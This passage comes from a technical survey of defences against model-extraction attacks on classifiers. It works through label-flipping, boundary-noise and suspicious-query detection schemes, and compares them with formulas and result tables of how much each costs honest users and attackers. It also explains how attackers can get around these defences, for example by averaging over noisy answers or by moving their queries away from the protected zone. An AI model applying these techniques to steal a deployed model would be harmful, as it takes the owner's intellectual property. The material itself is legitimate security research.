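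The service could also refuse repeated and nearly repeated queries. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse defences that compare new queries with earlier ones, and derive upper bounds on how many attacks they can detect at a given rate of false alarms. The attackers they study are searching for adversarial examples, not stealing models, but an honest customer who sends several frames of the same video would pose a similar problem for a service that looks for repeated queries.

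Fixed flips alter the same share of answers as fresh flips, but the harm keeps falling on the same people. A loan applicant who suspects a mistake can apply again under fresh flips and will probably get the true answer. If the flips are fixed, a wrongly refused applicant gets the same false refusal every time, so applying again seems to confirm it.

### Noise that grows towards the boundary

Proposition 1 does not apply if some inputs get a false answer half the time or more, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard this kind of noise as the more promising defence. Their example is from *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (2014), in which Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang describe a randomised classifier that draws new weights for every query. They compared it with two classifiers that kept the same weights, one of which added random noise to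 the score before taking its sign. The attacker's copy was least accurate when the weights changed with each query.

The protection comes from how the false answers are distributed. In a simplified version of the defence that Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyse, the service adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each true weight. For an input scaled to length 1 and at distance *z* from the boundary, the score then also varies with standard deviation σ, and the answer is false whenever the noise pushes the score across zero. This happens with probability Φ(−*z*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *t*.

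When σ = 0.1, an honest user whose input lies 0.3 from the boundary gets a false answer about once in 740 queries. The rate is 16% at a distance of 0.1 and 46% at 0.01.

Binary search is efficient because its queries get close to the boundary, but here the answers are least reliable near the boundary. At a small distance *z* from it, 1/(1 − 2r)² is roughly 1.6σ²/*z*², so each time the attacker halves the distance, a reliable vote needs four times as many repeats. At σ = 0.1, the factor is about 2 at a distance of 0.1, about 160 at 0.01 and nearly 16,000 at 0.001.

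Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that about half of these answers are false by recording the inputs that dimension coupling generates and classifying each with 1,000 randomly drawn classifiers. On some inputs the false label may be more common than the true one, and the attacker cannot tell which inputs these are.

Averaging over random inputs avoids the problem, because inputs far from the boundary add the most along the true weights, and the service answers those almost truthfully. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the attack needs this many queries:

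d × max(1, dσ²)/ε²

The noise enters only through the term *d*σ². For a classifier with 64 inputs, that term stays below 1 until σ exceeds 0.125, so up to that point the attacker needs no extra queries under the formula. Beyond it, doubling σ quadruples the number of queries, but also gives more honest users false answers. The attacker doesn't have to know σ, and can instead guess a value and raise it if the average comes out too short.

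The constant in the proof, (15π)² or about 2,200, is very conservative, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest dividing it by 100 or 1,000 in practice.

### How much of the slowdown comes from the defence

Random sampling is slow even against an undefended service, so the defence accounts for only part of the 10 million queries that averaging needed to get within 0.001 of the true weights. A classic result in learning theory, quoted by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, is that a learner needs about *d*/η random, correctly labelled examples to find a linear classifier with *d* features that errs on a share η of inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two classifiers whose weights are a small distance ε apart disagree on a share ε/π of them. A learner with 30 features, as in a standard breast-cancer data set, therefore needs roughly 30π/ε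 examples to get within ε of the true weights.

| Distance from the true weights | Chosen queries, no defence | Random queries, no defence | Random queries, 2014 defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100 | about 1,000 | at most 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 300 | about 100,000 | about 10 million |

The figure of 300 queries was measured on the breast-cancer data. The attack needed another 100 queries to get within 0.0001, and the figure of 100 for a distance of 0.1 is extrapolated backwards from that trend. The random-query figures without a defence are estimated from the formula, and the last column gives the rounded results for averaging. All of these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

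The defence therefore multiplies the queries needed by at most about ten for a rough copy and by about 100 for a precise one if the attacker was already sampling at random. If the attacker could construct inputs near the boundary, it multiplies the queries for a precise copy by about 33,000, because it removes that attacker's whole advantage over random sampling.

A competitor may want only a rough copy. A copy whose weights are 0.1 from the true ones gives different answers on about 3% of evenly spread inputs. Honest users' inputs aren't evenly spread, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

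Averaging works against the 2014 classifier because the noise is symmetrical around the true weights. If an owner could choose the flip rate separately for each input, the false labels could bias the average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that plain averaging fails in that case, even if no input's label is flipped more often than some rate *r* below one half. They cite a modified perceptron, a learning rule that corrects its weights after mistakes, which still works with about *d* log(1/ε)/(1 − 2r)² labels.

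### Limits for any pattern of wrong answers

Carefully placed errors can in principle force an attacker to make many more queries than random errors do. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite general bounds for a learner that must find a model from a known family. Let *d* now stand for the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Let ν be the share of answers that the best model in the family gets wrong. If a service falsifies a share *a* of the owner's labels, ν is at most *a*, because the owner's model disagrees with only that share.

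A learner who samples inputs at random needs about *d*(ν + ε)/ε² examples to come within ε of that best error rate. At ε = 1%, that is 100*d* examples with no false answers and 600*d* with 5% false answers. This sixfold increase becomes 51-fold at ε = 0.1%. Random flips at the same 5% rate increase the number of examples by a leading factor of only 1.23. A learner who chooses which inputs to label needs at least about *d*ν²/ε² labels, or 25*d* at ε = 1% with 5% false answers.

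These bounds don't give the owner a defence, because they show only that each learning algorithm needs that many examples on some arrangement of inputs and labels. That arrangement may differ between algorithms, and it need not resemble the owner's model or customers. The owner would also have to place the false answers without knowing which algorithm the attacker will use.

Restricting the attacker's inputs can matter more than flipping answers. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) cites a result of Diakonikolas and colleagues on linear classifiers whose boundary may lie far from the centre of the data. A learner who can only choose which examples to label from an existing collection gains little from the choice unless the collection is exponentially large in the number of input features, *d*. A learner who can construct inputs needs far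 fewer labels, about min(1/*p*, 1/ε) plus *d* times a power of log(1/ε), where *p* is the share of inputs with the rarer label. The guarantee in this second case is only for an error within a constant multiple of the best possible. A service that could turn away constructed inputs would make the attacker's search much less efficient without falsifying any answers, though some honest inputs might look constructed too.

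An attacker who gets enough answers can eventually defeat any defence that keeps the model useful. *OML* (2024), which deals with models that owners distribute but that answer only authorised queries, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. To keep a clone's error above ε, except with probability δ, the owner must give out fewer answers than (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² times an unspecified constant. The theorem shows that staying under this cap is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

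If random flips slow a learner by the leading factor, an owner who flips 5% of answers could sell about 23% more answers before reaching the same exposure. Honest users of a 95% accurate model would lose 4.5 points of accuracy.

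## Experiments that flip labels at random or near the boundary

The formulas for linear classifiers predict that flipping labels at random harms honest users more than it harms an attacker. Experiments on trained neural networks mostly support this. Flipping only the answers near the decision boundary reduces the harm to honest users, but attackers who send ordinary inputs then also get fewer false labels.

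### Random flips on graph neural networks

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, tested random flipping on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation database. These networks use each node's own data and its links to other nodes. The service returned only a class label for each node, and the defence flipped 10% of these labels at random.

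Their attacker has plenty of unlabelled data from the same source as the owner's but can send very few queries, so the attack takes as little as possible from the service:

1. Run every available node through an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers.
2. Sort the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries, and query the node closest to the centre of each cluster.
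3. Train a small classifier on the encoder's output with the returned labels, leaving the encoder unchanged.

In the inductive setting, where the model must classify nodes absent from its training graph, the attacker sent 100 queries and used an encoder with random, untrained weights. In the transductive setting, where all nodes belong to one fixed graph, the attacker trained the encoder on the graph without labels and then sent only 10 queries.

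The table gives the inductive results, averaged over three runs. Podhajski and colleagues say that flipping reduces the service's accuracy but did not measure by how much. The third column is therefore an estimate of the accuracy with flipping, calculated as 90% of the undefended accuracy. This ignores the few flips that correct a mistake.

| Data set | Service, no flips | Service, 10% flips (estimate) | Clone, no flips | Clone, 10% flips |
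|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| CS | 93.9% | 84.5% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 83.7% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.3% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Honest users lose between 7 and 10 points of accuracy, while the clone loses between 0.5 and 4.3. The clone's 0.5-point drop on CS is well within the variation between runs. On Physics, the clone is more accurate than the service it copied.

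The clone's fidelity seems to fall more, probably because Podhajski and colleagues compared the clone with the flipped answers. A clone that ignored the flips completely would show the same drop. On Physics, fidelity fell from 92.7% to 84.1%, and 90% of 92.7% is 83.4%. The same calculation comes within about three points of the reported fidelity on Reddit, CS and Photo. WikiCS doesn't fit this explanation, because fidelity there hardly changed.

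The damage also depends on how the attacker trains. When the attacker trained the whole network on the returned labels, including the encoder, its score fell from 47.0% to 28.6% on Reddit and from 81.2% to 68.1% on Photo, but did not fall on CS. An adaptive attacker would use the method with the fixed encoder instead.

Flips reduce the clone's accuracy more when the attacker has only 10 labels. On average one of them is false, though about 35% of the time none is. On Pubmed, a citation network, the clone's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, while honest users of the 80% accurate service would lose at most 8 points. This comparison is rough because results varied by 6 or 7 points between runs. When the attacker picked the 10 nodes at random, the clone's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 42.2% on Cora and rose from 51.3% to 54.2% on Citeseer, and results varied even more between runs.

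Podhajski and colleagues tested the defence only at these two query budgets, so their results don't show how many times more queries an attacker would need. The leading factor for linear classifiers would put that number at about 1.6 when 10% of labels are flipped.

### Why a clone can outgrow its false labels

Independent flips leave the true label the most common one among similar inputs, so a network that fits the labels best on average still predicts it. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, prove a version of this for two classes. If the service flips each answer with a probability below one half, an attacker who picks the model with the lowest expected disagreement recovers the owner's model exactly. Above one half, the attacker gets the reverse of the model, which is just as useful once the attacker notices the reversal.

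The proof does not account for a small budget or for how networks train in practice. A large network can memorise individual false labels if it trains for long enough, and with ten examples a single false label can move the boundary a long way. Attackers can reduce the risk by stopping early or by training fewer parameters, as Podhajski and colleagues did when they fixed the encoder. They can also choose a type of model that is less affected by false labels. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compares ten types, eight of which reach about 96% accuracy or more on clean data. Because these eight are so close in accuracy, a user or an attacker can choose among them by their resistance to flipped labels.

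Very low flip rates seem to have no measurable effect on a clone's accuracy. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence that mainly distorts probabilities but also deliberately flips labels on the inputs where the model is least certain. The defence altered at most 0.2% of labels, and the accuracy of a clone trained on labels alone stayed within the normal variation between training runs.

Unlike random flips, errors that follow a simple pattern can be learned by a clone. *Model Privacy* (2025) contrasts independent flips with adding a constant to a linear classifier's score, which moves its decision boundary. Every altered answer then lies in one strip beside the original boundary, and a clone trained on enough answers copies the moved boundary. The clone and the service then disagree with the owner's model on about the same share of inputs, so honest users lose about one point of agreement for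 each point the attacker loses. With random flipping, honest users lose more than that for each point lost by an attacker with many queries.

### The boundary differentially private layer

Random flipping also alters many answers that give an attacker little information. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposed flipping only the answers to queries near the decision boundary, using a "boundary differentially private layer" between the model and the user. The layer borrows from differential privacy, a way of adding noise to answers so that they reveal little about any one secret fact. The design assumes that attackers search near the boundary while honest users mostly send inputs far from it. *CITED* (2026), which proposes a defence for graph neural networks, states the same assumption.

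The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer than Δ to the boundary falls in the protected zone. A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the layer tests each query by raising and lowering one feature at a time by Δ, stopping if the model's label changes. A changed label proves that the query is in the zone. If the owner measures distance by adding up the changes in all features and the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, the test also finds every query in the zone.

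For a query in the zone, the layer keeps the true label with probability

1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and otherwise returns the other label. Here ε is a privacy setting, and a smaller value means more noise. At ε = 0.64 the layer flips about 22% of the answers in the zone. At ε = 0.01, the value in most of the experiments, it flips about 46.5%, so an answer there is hardly better than a coin toss.

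The layer stores each answer and returns it if anyone repeats the query. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that without this storage the layer cannot protect against a later attack. Taking a majority vote over fresh answers would still take many queries, because the leading factor at this flip rate is 200.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on Mushrooms, a data set of 8,124 mushrooms labelled poisonous or edible, and Adult, 48,842 census records labelled by whether income exceeds $50,000. They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a small neural network on each. The attacker knew the type of model, started with pairs of oppositely labelled inputs, and searched for the boundary along the line between each pair.

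Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, later extended the layer to more than two classes. When a query is in the zone, the extended layer uses the class on the other side of the nearest boundary as the false label. They also tested it on image classifiers against an attacker who queried with small ImageNet photographs, chosen either at random or partly for being close to the boundary.

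Zheng and colleagues report "utility", the share of answers that the layer leaves unchanged, so the altered-answer rate is one minus utility. They do not report what share of honest queries falls in the zone, but dividing the altered-answer rate by 46.5% gives an estimate.

| Target and attack | Drop in clone fidelity | Altered-answer rate | Implied share of honest queries in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
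| Mushrooms and Adult, boundary search | up to 12 points | roughly 10% to 20%, higher for logistic regression on Adult | roughly 22% to 43%, or more |
| MNIST, random photographs | 1.5 points | under 10% | under 22% |
| MNIST, photographs near the boundary | 4 points | under 10% | under 22% |
| CIFAR-10, random photographs | 1.5 points | under 10% | under 22% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs near the boundary | 2.7 points | under 10% | under 22% |

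These shares cast doubt on the assumption that honest users stay away from the boundary. On Mushrooms and Adult, the zone seems to have contained at least a fifth of ordinary test inputs, and for one model more than two fifths. The 12-point drop in fidelity overstates the protection, because Zheng and colleagues plotted it for queries in the zone. The clone probably lost less fidelity over all inputs.

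In one example used to defend a layer that alters some of a classifier's answers, an attacker used 15,000 queries to raise a clone's fidelity, or agreement with the original, from 90% to 97%. The layer cancelled that gain while altering 11% of answers, which was counted as a loss of about 1,500 queries. But honest users keep receiving altered answers for as long as the service runs, and the attacker still has a clone with about 90% fidelity. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) also notes that fidelity could approach 90% with many queries despite the layer.

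Zheng and colleagues also compared the layer with uniform random flipping on Mushrooms. They adjusted the random flip rate until clones made under either defence had about the same overall fidelity, and found that the layer's clone was 5 to 7 points worse inside the zone. They don't report that flip rate, so the experiment doesn't show which defence altered fewer answers to honest users.

### From altered answers to lost accuracy

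Flips near the boundary lower accuracy by less than the share of answers they alter, as in the invented table. Suppose 4% of honest queries fall in the zone, a two-class model is right on 60% of those, and the service flips 30% of its answers to them. The flips change 1.2% of all answers to honest queries, 0.72% from right to wrong and 0.48% from wrong to right, so benign accuracy falls by 0.24 points.

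In general, with two classes, the loss is

zone share × flip rate × (2 × accuracy in the zone − 1)

Zheng and colleagues' 10% altered-answer rate could mean an accuracy loss of 2 percentage points if the model was right on 60% of queries near the boundary, or 9 points if it was right on 95%. Their utility figures would be the same in both cases.

As the zone widens, the accuracy loss grows faster than the number of altered answers. Suppose the owner doubles the zone to 8% of traffic, and the model is right on 80% of the added queries because they lie further from the boundary. The altered-answer rate doubles to 2.4%, but the accuracy loss rises from 0.24 to 0.96 points. Zheng and colleagues found that the width mattered more than the noise setting for both the defender and the attacker. Widening the zone from Δ = 1/64 to 1/8 cut fidelity by up to 12 points, while lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01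 cut it by up to 4. For neural networks, 1/32 was hardly better than 1/64, so a narrow zone with little accuracy loss also gave little protection.

With more classes, a flip is less likely to correct a mistake. If the 4% example had ten classes and the service chose the false label at random from the other nine, a flip would give the right class only 4.4% of the time, and the loss would be 0.67 points. The extended layer reduces this loss by choosing the neighbouring class. If that class is right for 30% of queries in the zone, the loss is 0.36 points. But more classes also mean more boundaries for honest inputs to fall near. Ten classes form 45 pairs and 100 classes form 4,950, though many pairs may not share a boundary.

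The share of inputs near the boundary also depends on the number of features. Suppose inputs are scaled to length 1 and spread evenly in all directions, and a linear classifier's boundary passes through their centre. With 113 features, as in Mushrooms, about 8% of inputs lie within a straight-line distance of 0.01 of the boundary. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, about 42% do. Photographs aren't spread evenly, so the real share could be very different, but a zone width that affects few answers for a small table of data may affect many for images.

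The one-feature-at-a-time test has the opposite effect. If all the weights are the same size, changing one of *d* features by Δ moves the input only Δ/√*d* towards the boundary. With Δ = 1/7, the test would detect only CIFAR-10 images within about 0.0026 of the boundary, and would need up to 6,144 extra runs of the model per query. Zheng and colleagues suggest sampling the features to save time. They also warn that the test may behave unexpectedly with thousands of features, because the altered images may no longer resemble real ones, and propose measuring distance inside the network instead.

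Their extended paper also describes a version in which the flip rate falls gradually with distance from the boundary. This version reduced fidelity by a further 4 points for logistic regression while altering a similar share of answers, but it also flips answers in clear-cut cases. At their setting of Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, the formula gives a flip rate of 36% at a distance of 1/8 and still 12% at a distance of 1.

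### Attackers who query away from the boundary

In the image experiments, the layer lowered the fidelity of an ordinary attacker's clones by only 1.5 points, because random photographs seldom fall in the zone and most of their labels are therefore true. Attackers who selected inputs near the boundary lost 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attacker can stop selecting such inputs. *ADS-C* similarly reports that heavy distortion concentrated on near-boundary inputs has little effect on what a clone learns.

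Xian and colleagues used an algorithm to find where an attacker should move its queries, testing it against several defences for a simple linear classifier. Inputs that began in regions with flipped labels gradually moved into regions with true labels, though some settled on the defended service's boundary. With a network that told handwritten 2s from 8s, clones trained on inputs optimised this way in nearly every case agreed with the owner's model more often than the defended service did. The algorithm needed probabilities rather than labels, so an attacker who sees only labels might do less well.

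An attacker who avoids the zone still has to guess the boundary's position inside it. Xian and colleagues illustrate how much this can protect the owner with an example in which 20% of queries fall in the zone. The service answers those by coin toss, which alters 10% of all answers. If another model of the same type gives the opposite label everywhere in the zone and the same label elsewhere, it fits the answers as well as the owner's model does. An attacker who picks between the two at random disagrees with the owner's model on either 0% or 20% of queries. The average is 10%, the same as the share of answers altered for honest users. Xian and colleagues interpret Zheng and colleagues' results the same way. As the number of queries grew to 20,000, the share of answers left unchanged and the clone's fidelity both moved towards 80%.

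That argument holds only if each answer in the zone is an exact coin toss. At ε = 0.01, the layer keeps 53.5% of true labels, and its privacy guarantee limits what an attacker can infer from any two answers, but not from thousands together. If 4,000 of an attacker's 20,000 queries fall in the zone, the true model agrees with about 2,141 of those answers and the opposite model with about 1,859. The gap of roughly 280 is more than four times its standard deviation of 63, so the attacker could usually tell the two models apart. Choosing among many similar models would take more queries. The owner could make every answer in the zone a true coin toss by setting ε to zero, but honest users with borderline cases would then learn nothing from the service.

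A service that flips labels for all users must do so rarely to remain useful. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that this is why such flips offer minimal protection against hard-label attacks, and it favours altering only the answers to queries that look suspicious.

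## Experiments that give false answers to suspicious or unfamiliar queries

A service that could recognise an attacker's queries could falsify nearly all of its answers to them and leave honest users' answers unchanged. In experiments, such defences reduce clone accuracy much more than label flipping does, often while honest users lose less than two points of accuracy. Most of these experiments simulate attackers who query with unfamiliar inputs, and several of the defences protect much less when the service returns only labels.

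### The bet on unfamiliar queries

An owner usually trains a classifier on a private collection, and an attacker without similar data has to query it with something else. Many of the experiments use two attacks of this kind. KnockoffNets sends photographs from a different collection, such as CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts with a small set of real images and repeatedly makes altered versions of them, changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the clone's error.

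Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, measured a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence as the highest probability it gave to any class. Confidence was mostly high on honest test images and lower on queries from two model-stealing attacks, so they proposed treating low confidence as a sign that a query is out-of-distribution.

The owner assumes that attackers lack data resembling honest queries and that honest users' inputs resemble the training data. Most of these experiments use held-out test images from the owner's own collection as the honest queries, so their design makes the second assumption largely true.

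### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence answers a query in three steps:

1. The model *f* classifies the input, and the service compares the highest class probability, y_max, with a threshold τ. A value below τ marks the query as out-of-distribution. To make the test sharper, the owner also trains *f* on a set of outlier images, such as ImageNet photographs for a CIFAR-10 model, so that it gives every class about the same probability on unfamiliar inputs.
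2. A second model, the misinformation model, produces a false answer. Its training loss is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class, so it learns to put almost no probability there.
3. The service returns a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, with weight α on the misinformation model and 1 − α on *f*.

The weight depends on the confidence:

α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

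Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. At that value, α is 0.7% when the confidence is 0.005 above the threshold and 99.3% when it is 0.005 below, so outside that narrow range the blend comes almost entirely from one model. A hard-label service would return the blend's top class, which is nearly always the label from one model or the other. Raising τ catches more attack queries but also more honest ones.

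They compared this with Prediction Poisoning, a defence by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz that alters the answers to all queries. A clone learns by adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the returned probabilities. Prediction Poisoning searches for probabilities that turn this adjustment as far as possible from the correct direction, and mixes them into the answers in a proportion the owner chooses. A larger proportion misdirects the clone's training more, but also changes the top class in more of the answers honest users receive.

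Kariyappa and Qureshi plotted benign accuracy against clone accuracy as the owner strengthened each defence against a KnockoffNets attacker with 50,000 queries. On Flowers-17, a small collection of flower photographs, the undefended model was 98.2% accurate. When each defence had lowered that to about 91%, the clone was 63.6% accurate under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. That is a gap of 49.3 points, but honest users had by then lost about 7 points of accuracy. The abstract's claim that they lose under 0.5% goes with a smaller drop in clone accuracy, of up to 40%.

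At the far end of the Prediction Poisoning curve, benign accuracy fell to zero while the clone was still close to 50% accurate on MNIST and Flowers-17. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute this to the strong correlation between the altered and true probabilities, which still allows a clone to learn.

The Adaptive Misinformation experiments also included attackers who kept only the top label. With KnockoffNets, these attackers got worse clones than those who used the probabilities. With JBDA, the top label sometimes gave the better clone, and there Adaptive Misinformation only matched Prediction Poisoning or slightly beat it. Its large lead on Flowers-17 is therefore weak evidence that it would have the same advantage in a service that returns only labels.

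### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm is an honest query that the service treats as suspicious. Let *s* be the share of honest queries that the service flags, *c* the share of those that the undefended model would have answered correctly, *w* the chance that the defence turns a correct answer into a false one, and *g* the chance that it turns a wrong answer into the correct one. Benign accuracy then falls by

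s × (c × w − (1 − c) × g)

Suppose a service with ten classes flags 3% of honest queries and answers each with a random label. If the model would have been right on 95% of the flagged queries, 90% of those now get a false label, because one random draw in ten gives the right class. Accuracy falls by 0.03 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 2.6 points. The random labels also correct a few of the model's mistakes, but this recovers less than 0.02 points. The altered-answer rate, meaning the share of honest queries whose label changes, is 0.03 × 0.90, or 2.7%.

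A confidence test flags the queries on which the model is least sure, so *c* is probably lower in practice. If the model would have been right on only 60% of the flagged queries, the loss is 1.5 points. The altered-answer rate is still 2.7%, and the whole loss falls on honest users with difficult inputs.

*D-ADD* measures how well a plain confidence test separates honest queries from unfamiliar ones. With its threshold set to flag 5% of honest test images, the test let through 34% of CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 model and 60% of CIFAR-10 images sent to a CIFAR-100 model. An attacker with 50,000 queries would get about 17,000 true labels from the CIFAR-10 model, while its honest users would lose up to about 4 points of accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi's outlier training, which the comparison did not include, should do better.

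### Ensembles, energy scores and flagged accounts

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi later replaced the single model with an ensemble of diverse models. They trained several networks together to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, and a small extra network picks which one answers each query. An attacker who sends unfamiliar inputs therefore collects contradictory labels. This design needs no threshold, but honest users can still get a wrong label on an input where the networks disagree.

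Categorical Inference Poisoning, proposed by Zhang, Hua and colleagues in 2023, flags queries by their "energy", a number calculated from the model's raw class scores that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. The owner collects examples of attack queries in advance and trains the model to widen the energy gap between them and honest inputs. The service poisons its answers to the flagged queries. In *D-ADD*'s comparison, where attackers received probabilities, the defence lowered the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone from 82.4% to 12.9% on Flowers-17, but only from 87.1% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.2% to 87.2% on MNIST.

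*A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents AMAO, a defense that uses a confidence test on single queries to decide which customers to distrust. The test first divides the model's raw scores by a constant above 1, which makes the model less overconfident on attack images. A customer's suspicion score is the share of their queries that fail the test. Jiang and colleagues recommend at least 50 queries before an owner relies on the score.

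Once AMAO has flagged a customer, it answers one query in every 16 with the least likely class. It aims to choose the query with the largest gap between the model's highest and lowest class probabilities. Because queries arrive one by one, it observes about the first five in each group of 16 without changing their answers. It then changes the answer to the next query whose gap exceeds all those before it, or to the last in the group if none does. An honest customer flagged by mistake would lose about 6 points of accuracy, because AMAO changes confident answers, which are nearly always right.

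Jiang and colleagues also use adversarial training, in which the model learns from slightly altered images so that small changes no longer alter its label. Attackers who alter images to cross the decision boundary then need more queries. Adversarial training lowered clone accuracy in every test, and by more when the attacker received only labels. With the complete defence, honest users lost less than 3% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues attribute this loss to the adversarial training, since they expect the detector to flag almost no honest users. At one false answer in 16, AMAO lowered the accuracy of label-only clones more than DAWN did, a watermarking method that alters a small share of answers.

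D-ADD, from 2025, scores a whole window of an account's recent queries. Single queries are hard to judge, because some honest images look odd and some attack images look normal, but a group of images from the wrong collection differs from the training data as a group. The steps are:

1. Take the output of the model's own encoder for the new image, called its features. Move the features towards the centres of the classes that the model finds likely, which helps honest images that differ slightly from the training data.
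2. Add the result to the account's last 16 or 32 queries. A new account starts with a window full of random training images.
3. Group the window by predicted class, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each group's features.
4. Compare each group with the training images of the same class, add up the distances weighted by group size, and return a random label if the total exceeds a threshold.

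With the subscript *r* for the training images and *a* for the account, the distance for one class is

‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^(1/2))

The first term measures how far the account's average image lies from the class average, and the second measures the difference in spread.

Scoring by window separated the groups far better than the confidence test. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, D-ADD let through 0.03% of the attack images on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on CIFAR-100. The owner can also set a much lower rate of false alarms. In the theft experiments, the threshold allowed almost no accuracy loss on training images. Test accuracy did not fall on CIFAR-10, but it fell by 0.28 points on MNIST and 0.37 points on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives the worst-case loss as under 0.1%, which contradicts these results. If the flagged CIFAR-100 images were as easy to classify as the rest,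 a loss of 0.37 points means the service flagged about 0.5% of the test images.

However, false alarms under D-ADD come in clusters. A customer whose images are unusual as a group stays above the threshold for as long as the window of queries looks the same, and on a ten-class service about nine in ten of that customer's answers would be wrong. An average accuracy loss of 0.3 points could therefore mean a slightly less accurate service for everyone or a useless one for one customer in 300.

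### Defences that retrain the served model

Isolation and Induction (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) builds the defence into the model's weights. The service runs no detector, so a query takes no extra computing time, and every account gets answers from the same model.

Guo and colleagues train the model alongside a simulated clone. On the owner's data, they adjust the model so that learning from its answers moves the clone away from the direction that true labels would move it. On a set of unfamiliar images, they adjust the model so that its probabilities match the clone's, which leaves the clone little to learn. The second part still relies on attackers sending unfamiliar inputs. Both parts work through the probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the top class avoids much of the intended effect.

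MeCo targets attackers who query with images from a generator. According to *D-ADD*, it randomises the input to disrupt the clone's training. MISLEADER, the averaged set of replacement models trained against a simulated attacker, does not assume that queries are unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues found that a clone of a single defended model succeeded best when it had the same architecture, so they mixed three architectures.

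### How much protection remains with hard labels

The tables bring together results from three groups of experiments. Guo and colleagues attacked with KnockoffNets. Cheng and colleagues and the *D-ADD* experiments used generated images. With probabilities, the generator there seeks images on which the clone and the service disagree, and with labels it follows the method of Sanyal and colleagues. *D-ADD* gives 20 million queries as the usual need of such attacks. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with the defence. The CIFAR-10 results are:

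| Defence | Tested by | Attack and query budget | Benign accuracy | Clone from probabilities | Clone from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Poisoning | Guo and colleagues | KnockoffNets, 50,000 | 94.7% → 94.3% | 79.6% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 65.1% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Guo and colleagues | KnockoffNets, 50,000 | 94.7% → 94.3% | 79.6% → 75.3% | 69.6% → 63.1% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | Guo and colleagues | KnockoffNets, 50,000 | 94.7% → 94.4% | 79.6% → 72.3% | 69.6% → 62.3% |
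| Isolation and Induction | Guo and colleagues | KnockoffNets, 50,000 | 94.7% → 94.3% | 79.6% → 69.5% | 69.6% → 60.3% |
| Categorical Inference Poisoning | *D-ADD* | KnockoffNets, 50,000 | 94.3% → not reported | 87.1% → 75.6% | not tested |
| D-ADD | *D-ADD* | Generated images, about 20 million | 94.3% → 94.3% | 91.1% → 10.5% | 89.0% → 10.2% |
| MeCo | Cheng and colleagues | Generated images, 20 million (probabilities), 8 million (labels) | 94.9% → 94.2% | 87.4% → 51.7% | 84.7% → 76.9% |
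| MISLEADER | Cheng and colleagues | Generated images, 20 million (probabilities), 8 million (labels) | 94.9% → 95.5% | 87.4% → 40.7% | 84.7% → 71.0% |

On CIFAR-100, Cheng and colleagues allowed 200 million queries with probabilities and 10 million with labels. The other budgets are the same.

| Defence | Benign accuracy | Clone from probabilities | Clone from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Poisoning | 76.6% → 75.4% | 50.9% → 37.4% | 27.4% → 18.6% |
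| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.6% → 75.0% | 50.9% → 24.1% | 27.4% → 16.0% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 76.6% → 75.4% | 50.9% → 43.8% | 27.4% → 20.5% |
| Isolation and Induction | 76.6% → 75.5% | 50.9% → 9.7% | 27.4% → 22.0% |
| Categorical Inference Poisoning | 74.5% → not reported | 49.3% → 32.8% | not tested |
| D-ADD | 74.5% → 74.2% | 52.3% → 1.1% | 68.7% → 2.9% |
| MeCo | 76.7% → 75.4% | 58.7% → 29.6% | 72.6% → 59.3% |
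| MISLEADER | 76.7% → 78.2% | 58.7% → 15.3% | 72.6% → 55.8% |

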